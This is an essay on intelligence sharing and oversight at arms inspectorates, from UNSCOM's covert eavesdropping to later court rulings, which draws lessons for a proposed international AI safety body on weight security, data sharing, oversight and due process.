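The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM also helped the IAEA with the nuclear programme. Two diplomats led it, Rolf Ekéus of Sweden until 1997 and then Richard Butler of Australia. Because Iraq could not freely export oil until it disarmed, Ekéus expected a quick technical job. In an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2000), he recalled that his first chemical weapons team found the remains of burned documents outside the laboratories. He concluded within months that Iraq was lying and that he would need intelligence.

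Some of UNSCOM's information came from equipment under the command of its chairman, Rolf Ekéus. The United States leased UNSCOM a U-2 reconnaissance plane with an American pilot, and German and later Chilean helicopter crews took a closer look at sites that seemed odd in its pictures. Ekéus said about 90% of these sites turned out to be innocent. Foreign intelligence services also supplied tips.

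Governments also lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Ekéus defended this in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) as a way to get good people without creating a permanent bureaucracy. Each expert signed a contract to report only to him, and he thought most of them kept to it. A government that wanted to know what its expert had seen had to ask Ekéus, who sometimes handed over an inspection report after deleting details such as the names of Iraq's foreign suppliers. He also worried about leaks to Iraq, so only he, the mission planner and the operations officer knew where a team would go next. The team found out after it arrived in Iraq.

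### The interception operation

Iraqi security units listened to the inspectors, followed their cars and moved forbidden material to keep it from them. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, proposed that the inspectors listen to the Iraqi units too. In 1995 he asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners, and in 1996 Ekéus approved their use. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, according to Time.

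According to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded them. The results came too late to help a team already on the road, but they taught UNSCOM how Iraq hid things. The units that hid the weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about his security, which gave the recordings a second use. Ekéus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

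By then he was having trouble getting the results. In September 1996 he complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions that year and received none of the data (Gellman, 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*).

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. Its technicians replaced the portable scanners with automatic stations, which sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency. Only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. Israeli analysts had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones and kept the rest. UNSCOM officials couldn't tell what was missing. At one point they were so suspicious that American officials invited them to the NSA's headquarters to look at the raw material.

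### The disclosures of 1999

American newspapers revealed the operation on 6 January 1999, and American officials confirmed it the same week. On 2 March, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported a second operation, which it said the United States had hidden from UNSCOM itself.

UNSCOM had cameras at weapons plants and research sites across Iraq. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and hid antennas inside them to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave traffic.

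| | Scanner operation | Camera-relay operation |
|---|---|---|
| What it intercepted | Coded radio messages of Iraqi security units | Ordinary military communications |
| Did UNSCOM's chairmen know? | Ekéus approved it, and Butler received results | Both denied it; sources said the CIA told only Duelfer |
| Use to the inspectors | Some, usually after a delay | None |
| Evidence | American officials confirmed it | Anonymous officials, and documents Gellman cited |

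American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international inspections, but thought discovery was unlikely and the stakes in Iraq were high enough to justify the risk. They also wanted a source that did not depend on UNSCOM's survival. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions anyway. British intelligence intercepted the agent's report and asked the NSA for an explanation, but did not get one.

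The evidence for the second operation is weaker than for the first. Vest and Madsen (1999) pointed out that the January press reports badly contradicted one another. One newspaper reported that a single CIA officer had set up a listening device in Baghdad, while a magazine reported that several military intelligence officers had planted bugs. Gellman's later report was much more detailed, but the US government neither confirmed nor denied it.

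### Four accounts that do not agree

American officials changed their account as the reports came out. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that on 6 January 1999 they acknowledged receiving intelligence from UNSCOM's inspectors but called it a by-product of the hunt for weapons. Until the next day, they denied using any of it for American purposes. A senior official also said that no American on the inspection teams had reported separately to Washington. In March, four government spokesmen declined to repeat any categorical denial.

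Ritter had resigned in August 1998. He accused the United States of pushing Britain and Israel out of the scanner operation to gain control of it, and then of withholding the results from UNSCOM. American officials replied that they had withheld the results only from Ritter, partly because of an investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. They said the automatic stations were meant to protect inspectors, whom the Iraqis might have caught with scanners. Both explanations may be true, since the switch to automatic stations made inspectors safer and also gave Washington control.

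Butler said he had never approved help that served another country's own purposes, which is compatible with the American account of the scanner operation. But UN officials told Gellman that Butler had also privately denied knowing of any eavesdropping under cover of inspections. That is hard to reconcile with the American statement that he received the intercepts. According to an associate, Butler said after hearing about the camera relays that he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers" if the allegations were true.

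Ekéus at first refused to believe the report about the cameras, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found any antennas. A year later he said that he didn't know whether it was true, and that such an operation would have been "stupid beyond belief". But in July 2002, according to BBC News, he told Swedish Radio that the United States had used the inspections to seek information on Iraq's security services and on Saddam Hussein's whereabouts. Within weeks, Iraq's ambassador to the UN sent the Security Council a letter about the interview (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*).

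Together, these accounts establish that the United States kept intelligence gathered through an operation that inspectors had begun for the UN, but not what it did with the material. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, says newspapers reported that the material had helped choose targets for the American and British air strikes of December 1998. The NZ Herald reported that Åke Sellström, a former Swedish inspector, later said some sites had been bombed only a week after inspectors visited them. An American spokesman told CBS News that nobody had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change Iraq's government.

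### What the affair cost

Before the revelations, Iraq had already stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, and the last staff had left just before the December air strikes. Vest and Madsen still thought the revelations ended UNSCOM, while Ekéus blamed the loss of unity in the Security Council. The revelations did more to prevent UNSCOM's return than to end its work. Russia called for its abolition, and Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC.

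Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that Iraq had worked on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away. The long absence also left governments with little independent evidence to set against the mistaken intelligence of 2003.

### Blix's changes

Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, became head of UNMOVIC in early 2000. His plan, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), made most staff UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government under Article 100 of the UN Charter. He would accept government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with his own approval. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a review panel had recommended using UN employees wherever possible.

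Ekéus objected that his own experts had been under the same obligations. He was right about the formal obligations, but his experts had depended on their governments for their pay and probably for their next job. The new rule reduced that dependence without removing it, since a UN employee can also hope to return to a ministry. The rule also had drawbacks. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by then, taking with them much of what the UN knew about Iraq's weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on recruitment and intelligence might hinder inspections.

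Blix called his rule on intelligence a "one-way street" in the Arms Control Today interview *Anticipating Inspections*. Governments could send him intelligence, but he would give them nothing in return. One specialist would receive all of it, and only that specialist and Blix could see it without the supplier's permission. Before Blix used a tip to choose a site or question an official, the supplier would decide whether this might expose its source. He would dismiss anyone he found working for an intelligence agency.

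The one-way rule would have kept UNMOVIC from running another joint listening operation, but it could not have stopped the antennas in the camera relays, because the information they collected never passed through UNSCOM. Hiring its own technicians would have given the UN a better chance of stopping them.

Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that Iraq still occasionally accused his staff of spying but never refused them access to a site. His staffing rules and the American and British troops gathering on Iraq's borders may both have helped.

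### Can a one-way rule last?

An intelligence service that never hears what became of its tips may stop sending them. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that the rule was a mistake. If inspectors report that a tip was wrong, the service can stop trusting the source. If they report finding smuggled equipment, the country that exported it can prosecute the seller and may be able to tell the inspectors what else the buyer ordered. The institute wanted a controlled exchange of relevant findings, and said that some of the best inspections of the 1990s had depended on such an exchange.

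Blix was less strict in practice than the phrase suggests. He accepted that he might have to tell suppliers what interested him, which could in itself show them what his inspectors did not know. He also reported to the Security Council, so its members, including the United States and Britain, received his official findings. Under the rule, he withheld the details of particular visits, such as the air defences an inspector had driven past.

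Governments kept sending intelligence under the rule. Britain's MI6 gave UN inspectors about 170 reports between December 2000 and March 2003. But the CIA acknowledged in 2004 that it had not told the inspectors about 21 of the 105 sites it had considered most likely to hold banned weapons. The American and British governments also had an unusually strong reason to share in those years, even without feedback, because they badly wanted inspectors to find something. An AI body would have to keep governments willing to share through long periods without a crisis.

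Feedback on intelligence also helps only if the supplier acts on it. Blix's staff visited many sites that intelligence services had named and found something at only three: some nuclear documents, a few missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. He said so publicly, yet American and British leaders did not seriously reconsider their sources before the invasion.

An AI body would probably do better to allow limited feedback on tips than to ban it entirely. Its intelligence officer could tell the agency that supplied a tip only whether it was right, wrong or still unresolved. Two former IAEA officials oppose any such feedback, because even that much would help an agency that had sent the tip in order to find out what a rival was hiding. The officer could refuse to answer when a tip concerned a government's own site, but answer when it concerned criminals. A body required to pass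 everything to the United States and China, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, could not make that distinction.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025, Iranian media published documents that they said Iran's intelligence ministry had taken from Israel. The outlets claimed the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed, and that Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, had worked closely with Israeli officials.

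Outsiders could not check whether the documents were genuine. Even a matching list of names would not have proved a leak, because Israel had other sources. Its agents had stolen Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and the UN Security Council had published the name of the best-known victim, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in a 2007 sanctions list.

A few weeks earlier, the IAEA had itself accused Iran of obtaining and analysing some of the agency's confidential documents. Grossi said this dated back several years.

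On 12 June, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials said the agency had given the attackers a pretext. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. His reply answered the complaint about his reports but not the claim about the scientists' names.

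Iran suspended cooperation by law in early July, and the inspectors left. They returned in late August and visited some undamaged sites that autumn, but not the bombed enrichment plants.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 22 June, after talks in Switzerland, American officials said that Iran had agreed to admit inspectors. Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, denied this and called the request an attempt to complete American spying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian IAEA interactions to continue, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesperson says*. The foreign ministry said only that contacts with the IAEA would continue under existing procedures. In August, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until there was an approved procedure for wartime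 inspections, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

Eslami made the most direct accusation in November, when he told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become an enemy and was "relaying information" to Iran's other enemies. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* reports that he also called this an abuse of an international organisation's powers. Neither that report nor Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) mentions any document, date or example to support the accusation. Prensa Latina reported that the IAEA did not immediately respond.

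The accusations therefore remain unproven, and they are not the only explanation for the loss of access. Tasnim gave a more practical one in June, arguing that Iran was safer while the United States did not know where Iran's enriched uranium was, and that inspectors would find out. This would be a problem even if nobody at the IAEA had ever leaked anything, because the agency reports to a Board on which the United States sits, and an accurate report on a bombed site would show the attackers what they had missed.

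Iraq had a similar worry. In a talk the IAEA reported in 2004, Blix accepted that Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence agencies about his conventional weapons, which could then become targets. Staffing rules and secure computers cannot remove this fear. The AI safety body could leave exact locations out of its reports to members, but the members would then have to trust its conclusions without seeing the details.

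### Theft by an outsider

A government can also steal an inspectorate's secrets without placing anyone inside it. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence officers, with British help, stopped four Russians beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their rented car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks, with its antenna pointing at the building. The Dutch government identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, expelled them, and made the case public that October. Russia said the men had been on a routine visit.

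The OPCW was then dealing with two cases that mattered to Russia: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and the chemical attack in Douma. According to the Dutch, the men planned to go on to Spiez, in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. A thief might have learned which laboratories had the samples, what they had found and who was giving evidence.

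The attempt failed because national intelligence services were watching. An international AI body would probably need the same protection, even though it could make the body more dependent on its host country. The Dutch had no great stake in the outcome of either case, but an AI body in Washington or Beijing would rely on a government it was supposed to check for its own security.

### What an AI body could leak

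An AI inspectorate might hold secrets that are more valuable, and easier to copy, than those UNSCOM held.

| Secret | Who might want it | What the owner could do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Rival developers, governments, criminals | Very little, because the copies would remain |
| An unrepaired software flaw | Hackers and intelligence agencies | Repair it, if customers install the update in time |
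| A data centre's layout | Saboteurs and military planners | Add guards and barriers; rebuilding could take years |
| The account named in a tip | The person using it | Look for the person's next account |

The body can avoid many of these risks by not holding secret information itself. Inspectors could test a model on the company's own computers and leave with only the results. If they found a software flaw, they could report it straight to the maker and record having done so. Data centre plans could be handled like sensitive nuclear designs. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises, as long as the designs remain available there for later checks.

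If inspectors need direct access to a model's weights, a secure room can make theft much slower. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the room's only link to the outside carried a million bits a second, copying would take about 93 days, and guards would have a good chance of noticing. They would also have to keep portable drives out. But a slow link would not stop an inspector from photographing or remembering a software flaw or a floor plan.

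Compartments limit how many people know each secret. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 3% with three people and about 39% with fifty, which shows why Ekéus told so few people where his teams were going. But when fewer people know, fewer can spot a mistake or a deception. In 1998 the United States used a compartment to decide who at UNSCOM could see the intercepts, and one of the two people given access was an American. An AI body should choose the members of each compartment itself and take them from countries with different interests, although some suppliers of intelligence would then refuse to share it.

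Staffing rules matter most for the people who install and repair equipment, if Gellman's account of the camera relays is right. An AI body that put monitoring devices in data centres would face the same danger. It could buy the parts from several countries, let the host take apart a few devices chosen at random, and have engineers of two nationalities present at every repair. These steps might not work, since Iraqi technicians examined the relay stations and apparently found nothing.

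Recruitment would be harder than it was for UNMOVIC. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for a few American and Chinese companies, and an inspector who hoped to return to one of them might favour it or bring it secrets from its rivals. The body could bar staff from inspecting a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected. A long wait would put off good candidates unless the body paid them while they waited.

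A log of who opened each file, and when, can help investigators find a thief, though it cannot stop the theft. It could also help a body facing an accusation like Iran's. If the accuser named a document, the body could let a few independent reviewers check the log to see who had opened it and whether anyone had copied it. The log would not include what someone had repeated in conversation, and a skilled intruder might alter it. As with AI companies' logs, a daily digital fingerprint of the log would make changes easier to detect, and the body could deposit each fingerprint with several rival governments.

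## Who oversees intelligence once it is shared

A log of who opened each file can expose an abuse only if someone independent reads it. For national intelligence services, that is the job of an oversight body, which may be a court, parliamentary committee or independent authority. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors read warrants at GCHQ and MI5 and question staff. An international AI body would have no such inspectors unless its members created them, and national oversight bodies would have little power to check its files to see how it handled a report their services had shared.

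### Where national oversight stops

In 2015, oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began a joint project on how their countries' services exchanged information about foreign terrorist fighters. Each investigated its own services and then compared methods and findings with the others, without exchanging anything classified. The five bodies' *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018) reports that each overseer could check only its own service's side of an exchange, either how the service had collected and sent data or how it had received and used data. None had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another overseer. At times they could not even discuss agreements between their services that all five already knew about.

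In some countries, overseers may review only what happens to the country's own nationals or residents. If an intelligence service there sends a file on a foreigner to an international body, perhaps nobody outside the service will ever check whether it should have.

Originator control, the supplier's veto over who else may see a report, can further limit what overseers see. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a comparison of EU countries, points out that the rule protects sources and also stops a report from circulating so widely that it seems to confirm itself. But if an overseer counts as an outsider, a service can refuse to show its own overseer a foreign report. The same comparison found that some countries withhold material supplied by international organisations from their parliamentary committees. France also withholds it from the independent experts who review its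 services. A French service could therefore act on a tip from an international AI body without those experts being able to read it.

The international body would probably be immune from national courts. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and no government may search its archives. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar privileges. Immunity is justified because a government under investigation could otherwise use its own courts to seize the inspectors' files.

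Immunity also blocks courts with better motives. Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica in 1995 tried to sue the UN in Dutch courts for failing to protect them. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that immunity barred the case, even though the relatives had no other way to bring a claim against the UN. An AI body's members could write a narrower immunity into its treaty, but they would have to do so at the start, because organisations seldom give up such protection later.

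### One conversation and four holders

Suppose a pharmacist lives under an authoritarian government outside Europe and thinks the police used a nerve agent on protesters. She asks an AI model run by a London company what traces the agent would leave in the body. The company's staff see her questions and worry that she wants to make a nerve agent.

They give the conversation to a British intelligence service. A 2008 British law lets anyone give the intelligence services information for their work, and the company probably needs no warrant because it was a party to the conversation. The service cannot tell what she intends, so it sends the record to the international AI body. The body's staff decide that her own government is best placed to investigate, and they pass the record to that government.

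| Who holds the record | Whose rules apply | Who might notice an abuse | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | British data protection law | The data protection regulator | The disclosure itself, if nobody complains |
| The British service | British intelligence law | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner | A volunteered record, if inspectors choose cases from a list of warrants |
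| The AI body | Its treaty and staff rules | Its own staff | What the next government does with the record |
| The pharmacist's government | Its own law | A national overseer, if it has one | Where the tip came from |

The police now know that she is investigating them, and they can arrest her on another charge without ever mentioning the tip. Everyone who handled the tip before them may have followed the rules, and each overseer could examine its own part of the chain and find nothing wrong. The British inspectors would have the best chance of stopping this, because they could ask why the service had sent out her name without limiting who might receive it, and no overseer could recall the record after that.

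### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The fullest legal treatment of such transfers is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The case began after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American NSA, leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013. Campaign groups and journalists complained that GCHQ intercepted communications in bulk, by tapping internet cables and searching the traffic, and that it obtained intercepted messages from the NSA. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence.

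The judges reasoned that the Convention would mean little if a government could avoid it by asking a country outside the Convention to intercept communications. A request to a foreign service therefore needs a basis in published national law, with clear rules on when a government's own services may make one. The receiving state must also have safeguards for examining, storing, passing on and deleting the material. Someone independent must supervise the system, and a later review must be possible.

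Britain passed this test by 12 votes to 5, according to CR-online's *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Its services could normally request unanalysed intercepts only if a British warrant already covered the communications. Without a warrant, a minister had to approve the request personally, and the government said no such request had ever been made. Four of the dissenting judges wrote in a joint opinion that they agreed with the rest of the judgment but not with this part (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues, 2021).

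The judges also set conditions for sending bulk intercepts abroad, and they expressly included transfers to international organisations:

- The sending state must have collected and stored the material lawfully.
- Its law must set out when it may transfer the material.
- It must make sure that the recipient can store the material securely and will restrict further disclosure.
- It must take extra care with confidential material, such as a journalist's.
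- Someone independent must be able to check the transfers.

The recipient does not have to match the sender's protections, and the sender does not need a new assurance for each transfer. Britain's transfer rules met the court's conditions, although the court found unanimously that the country's bulk interception system as a whole violated Article 8. One of the system's faults was that a minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants.

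Sweden did worse on transfers in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on the same day. The judges accepted that a state may need to send intelligence so that an international organisation can do its job. But Swedish law did not require the country's signals intelligence agency to weigh a person's privacy before sending material abroad, or to check whether the recipient would protect it. The Swedish government argued that the risk of abuse was limited because all the services involved wanted to keep secrets. But a recipient can keep a file secret and still use it to persecute someone, and the court found the government's argument insufficient.

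The Swedish case also shows that an active overseer can do little without a rule to enforce. Sweden's inspectorate had carried out 102 inspections in eight years, some of them on cooperation with other countries. Its task was to check that the agency obeyed the law, but the law did not address the privacy of people whose data went abroad.

The British judgment leaves two large gaps for AI. First, it dealt only with intercepts that Britain had requested, partly because the government said it was "implausible and rare" to receive them unasked. An AI body would routinely send unrequested warnings. Second, the judges did not examine material that foreign services had obtained without interception. They said the same safeguards should cover anything that might be an intercept, which could include a chat record of unknown origin. It is less clear which of these safeguards apply when an AI company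 is known to have volunteered the record.

Some later rulings help people like the pharmacist. In 2023, in a case brought by two men living outside Britain, the court held that people abroad can rely on Article 8 when British agencies intercept and examine their communications in Britain. Another dispute concerned how governments share data taken from a company's users. French investigators had copied messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with more than 66,000 handsets in 122 countries, and shared user data with British police. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning France* (2024) dismissed two users' complaints without a full judgment on the sharing.

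*National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026) argues that the court has been far too lenient. It says the court now checks whether a surveillance system has the right procedures but no longer properly considers whether the surveillance is worth the intrusion. This criticism matters for an AI body, which could have warrants, logs and inspectors and still collect far more than it needed.

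### Getting round limits at home

A service may be tempted to use the body to obtain records it could not lawfully collect itself. Suppose a Dutch service wants to read a Dutch citizen's conversations with an AI model but lacks the evidence to get approval. It tells the body that the citizen may be planning a cyberattack. The body asks the company for the records and sends them to all the countries concerned, including the Netherlands, so the service gets the conversations without applying for approval.

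Two governments could also use the body to exchange information about each other's citizens, if both had looser rules for spying on foreigners than on their own citizens. A separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights case *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* criticized Sweden for giving no overseer the power to check whether intelligence cooperation was used to evade national law.

The British rule on requests would be a good model. Before the body asked a company for records on a government's behalf, the government would have to certify that its own law allowed it to collect them, and give the reference number of the approval. The body would send the list of numbers to the country's overseer, who could look for requests without an approval. This would catch the Dutch service if it made a formal request, but not an official who mentioned a name in conversation and waited for an "unrequested"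 tip. The five European overseers name informal exchanges, at meetings or by phone, as one of the hardest things to review.

### Mass collection of conversations

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts, marriages and legal problems, often in more detail than they would put in an email. A government could argue that the body should search all these conversations for signs of planned attacks, since each company sees only its own users' conversations.

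Duroy and Scheinin give a mathematical reason to doubt that this would work. Terrorists' messages are so rare among ordinary ones that searching everybody's communications produces little of use. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and that a program flags 90 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged people would be an attacker.

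Companies run similar searches on their own services and face the same risk of flagging the wrong customer. A company can respond to a flag by asking for an explanation or suspending the account, but a government can put the customer on a watch list for years. Sharing that list with many countries spreads the mistakes further.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects privacy, may limit what states can do in the name of national security. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian order that the messaging company Telegram help decrypt users' messages, because complying would have weakened encryption for everyone. Duroy and Scheinin take the ruling to mean that privacy has a core that even national security cannot override. They warn that the ruling could remain an isolated judgment against Russia unless the court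 applies the same principle to a Western European state.

An AI body could avoid the question of oversight by never holding users' conversations. It could send companies a description of a dangerous pattern, let them search their own records, and accept only matches confirmed by a human reviewer. It would lose some ability to connect fragments of evidence from different companies, but that seems acceptable because a central store of private conversations would be a major target for thieves and a temptation to governments.

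### Repression and commercial advantage

Governments disagree about what counts as misuse. Most would agree that a plan to release a pathogen does, but a government might call a newspaper's investigation an influence campaign, or call an activist who tests a police database for flaws a hacker. It could then ask the body to find out which AI accounts the journalist or activist uses.

Such abuse can also happen in democracies. In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Bulgarian law gave no effective guarantees against arbitrary action when the secret services placed undercover agents in organisations and in professions such as law (Vassileva, 2026). Two months later, the court ruled against Bulgaria again in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), a case about the security agency's refusal to say whether it held intelligence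 on a human rights group and one of its members. Both applicants could take their complaint to the court, but most countries that might join a worldwide AI body are outside its jurisdiction.

Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course of AI development creates more. The clause on unfiltered information is one such pathway, because it would require the body to give Beijing any record it held of a conversation that identified a Chinese dissident.

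Shared intelligence could also be used for commercial espionage, which is less frightening but may be more common. Engineers paste unreleased code into AI models, and executives ask the models about takeovers. A rival that obtained an inspector's report on a frontier company could learn which research to copy. Governments also often describe economic espionage as something else. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, acknowledged that the United States had spied on European companies, but said it was looking for bribery. British law at the time of the *Big Brother Watch* case allowed bulk interception for the country's economic well-being, provided that national security was also involved. A company would want much tighter wording before it sent an AI body any information about its customers.

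### Overseers who work together

The Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law, has called on intelligence overseers to form networks because the services they oversee already have their own (de Jonge, 2022, *Closing the gap between debate and reality*). Two groups of overseers have since come to meet fairly regularly.

The older European partners have joined British, Canadian and Swedish overseers in the Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025). Nine bodies from eight countries signed its charter. Their heads meet once a year and their staff twice. The bodies can run joint projects, compare methods and help one another within the limits of national law.

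The bodies that oversee intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries meet as the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. According to the council's summary of its October 2025 meeting in London, the British and Australian members presented a case they had in common and discussed the laws on sharing information overseas. Members also compared how they review the agencies' use of AI. Australia's inspector-general described checking the rules that the country's signals agency uses to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret.

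All the council's representatives have security clearances, so they can discuss secrets that the first European project could not. But neither group has an inspectorate or can order a foreign service to open its files. The working group's charter is not legally binding, and neither was the council's original charter (Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, 2024), which members revised in 2025. Under both texts, what overseers may tell one another can depend on agreements between the services they oversee, so the services have some control over how closely their overseers can cooperate.

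According to the online forum about:intel, attempts at cooperation between overseers are rare and their success is hard to measure. The most likely benefit is that one overseer learns from another what to look for at home. A Danish inspector who hears how Belgian colleagues found a careless transfer can look for the same mistake in Denmark, even if the Belgians leave out every name.

### Letting overseers see shared intelligence

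The simplest fix would be for every sharing agreement to count a recipient's overseer as a recipient too. A service could then no longer cite originator control to keep a report from its own overseer. The five European bodies went further in 2018, suggesting that once services in two countries have both seen a report, their overseers should be able to discuss it with each other.

Intelligence services reply that wider review would reduce sharing. France told the judges in the *Big Brother Watch* case that states might refuse to transfer information without an assurance that the recipient would follow the third-party rule. The earlier invented example illustrates why this fear is reasonable. Sharing was worthwhile there only while the chance of exposure stayed below 7.5%. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the total chance is about 4.9% with five readers. Adding three overseers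 raises it to about 7.7%, so the service would keep the report to itself.

But overseers rarely need to see everything. If they read one report in ten, chosen at random after the operation ends, the average chance of exposure in the example rises to just 5.2%. The services would still have to act as though someone might check any report.

British experience also suggests that close allies can tolerate review. In 2016 GCHQ gave inspectors comprehensive details of how its Five Eyes partners could access some of its intercepts. The inspectors met the partners' representatives and watched a demonstration of the system, and the alliance continued. But they were mostly reviewing Britain's own material, and an American or Chinese service might object much more to foreign overseers reading its reports.

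### An inspector-general, limits and statistics

National overseers still could not enter the body's offices, so it needs its own inspector-general. The UN has had an internal oversight office since 1994. Its head serves a single five-year term and so has no reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. The AI body's inspector-general should have the same kind of term, and should also be able to read every file, including those under originator control, and order staff to delete a record. The power to order deletion is far from standard. The Norwegian overseer lacks it, for example, although the Dutch one can make binding decisions on complaints.

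An inspector-general could have asked why the pharmacist's name went to her own government, and could have stopped the next transfer of that kind. Finding out what the police did with her name would be much harder. Member states would have to agree to answer the inspector-general's questions, and the body would have to stop sending records to any that refused.

Purpose limits would give the inspector-general rules to enforce. The treaty could list the harms for which members may use shared records, such as biological attacks and serious cyberattacks, and forbid their use against peaceful political activity or for a company's benefit. The body would label each record with the purpose for which it was released. A government can evade such a limit by finding a second source for the same facts, so the body should also share less information. A warning that somebody had asked about nerve agents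 would have protected the pharmacist if it had left out her name, but it would have been of little use if she had been planning an attack. For requests like hers, the body could withhold the name until a second piece of evidence supported the suspicion.

Deletion dates limit how long a mistake can do harm. According to the government's account in *Big Brother Watch*, GCHQ normally took no more than a few months to delete communications that analysts had selected, but it kept any intelligence report that cited them. An AI body would need its deletion rules to cover such reports too, or a false suspicion would remain in them. It also could not be sure that a government receiving the data had erased its copies. Deletion can destroy evidence of abuse along with the private data, so the body could erase the conversation but keep a brief entry showing who had sent the record, who had received it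 and why.

Published statistics would let outsiders notice a drift towards mass collection. Britain's interception commissioner, for example, reported inspecting 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61% of those in force at year-end. The AI body could publish how many people's records it received, how many it passed to governments, how many requests it refused and how many cases led to action. It would have to combine small numbers, since a report of one case in one country might warn the suspect. If it had passed on records about 4,000 people and knew of action in only 30 cases, its members would have good reason to ask why it had sent the rest. The totals would not show whether the police had arrested someone like the pharmacist, so an inspector would still have to read individual files.

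## How the accused can answer secret evidence

Even an inspector who reads a whole file may miss an error in it, because often only the suspect knows the fact that would clear them. If an international AI body accused a woman of misusing AI, AI companies might close her accounts and chip makers might refuse her employer's orders. She could hardly defend herself if the evidence was a foreign intelligence report that nobody would let her read.

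The closest tested precedent is the UN's sanctions list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida, which now also covers Islamic State. People on the list have been challenging secret evidence for 25 years.

### The Kadi cases

A committee of the Security Council keeps the list. Every UN member must freeze the assets of those on it and stop them from travelling. Governments propose the names, and in 2001 they could get one added with very little explanation. Since 2006 a government has had to submit a detailed statement of its case, and since 2008 the committee has published a summary of its reasons. But the summary contains only what the government is willing to disclose from its statement.

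The committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States. The European Union froze his assets two days later. In December he sued, arguing among other things that he had not had a hearing. A lower EU court dismissed the case in 2005. Because the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision, the judges thought they could review it only for breaches of the most basic rules of international law.

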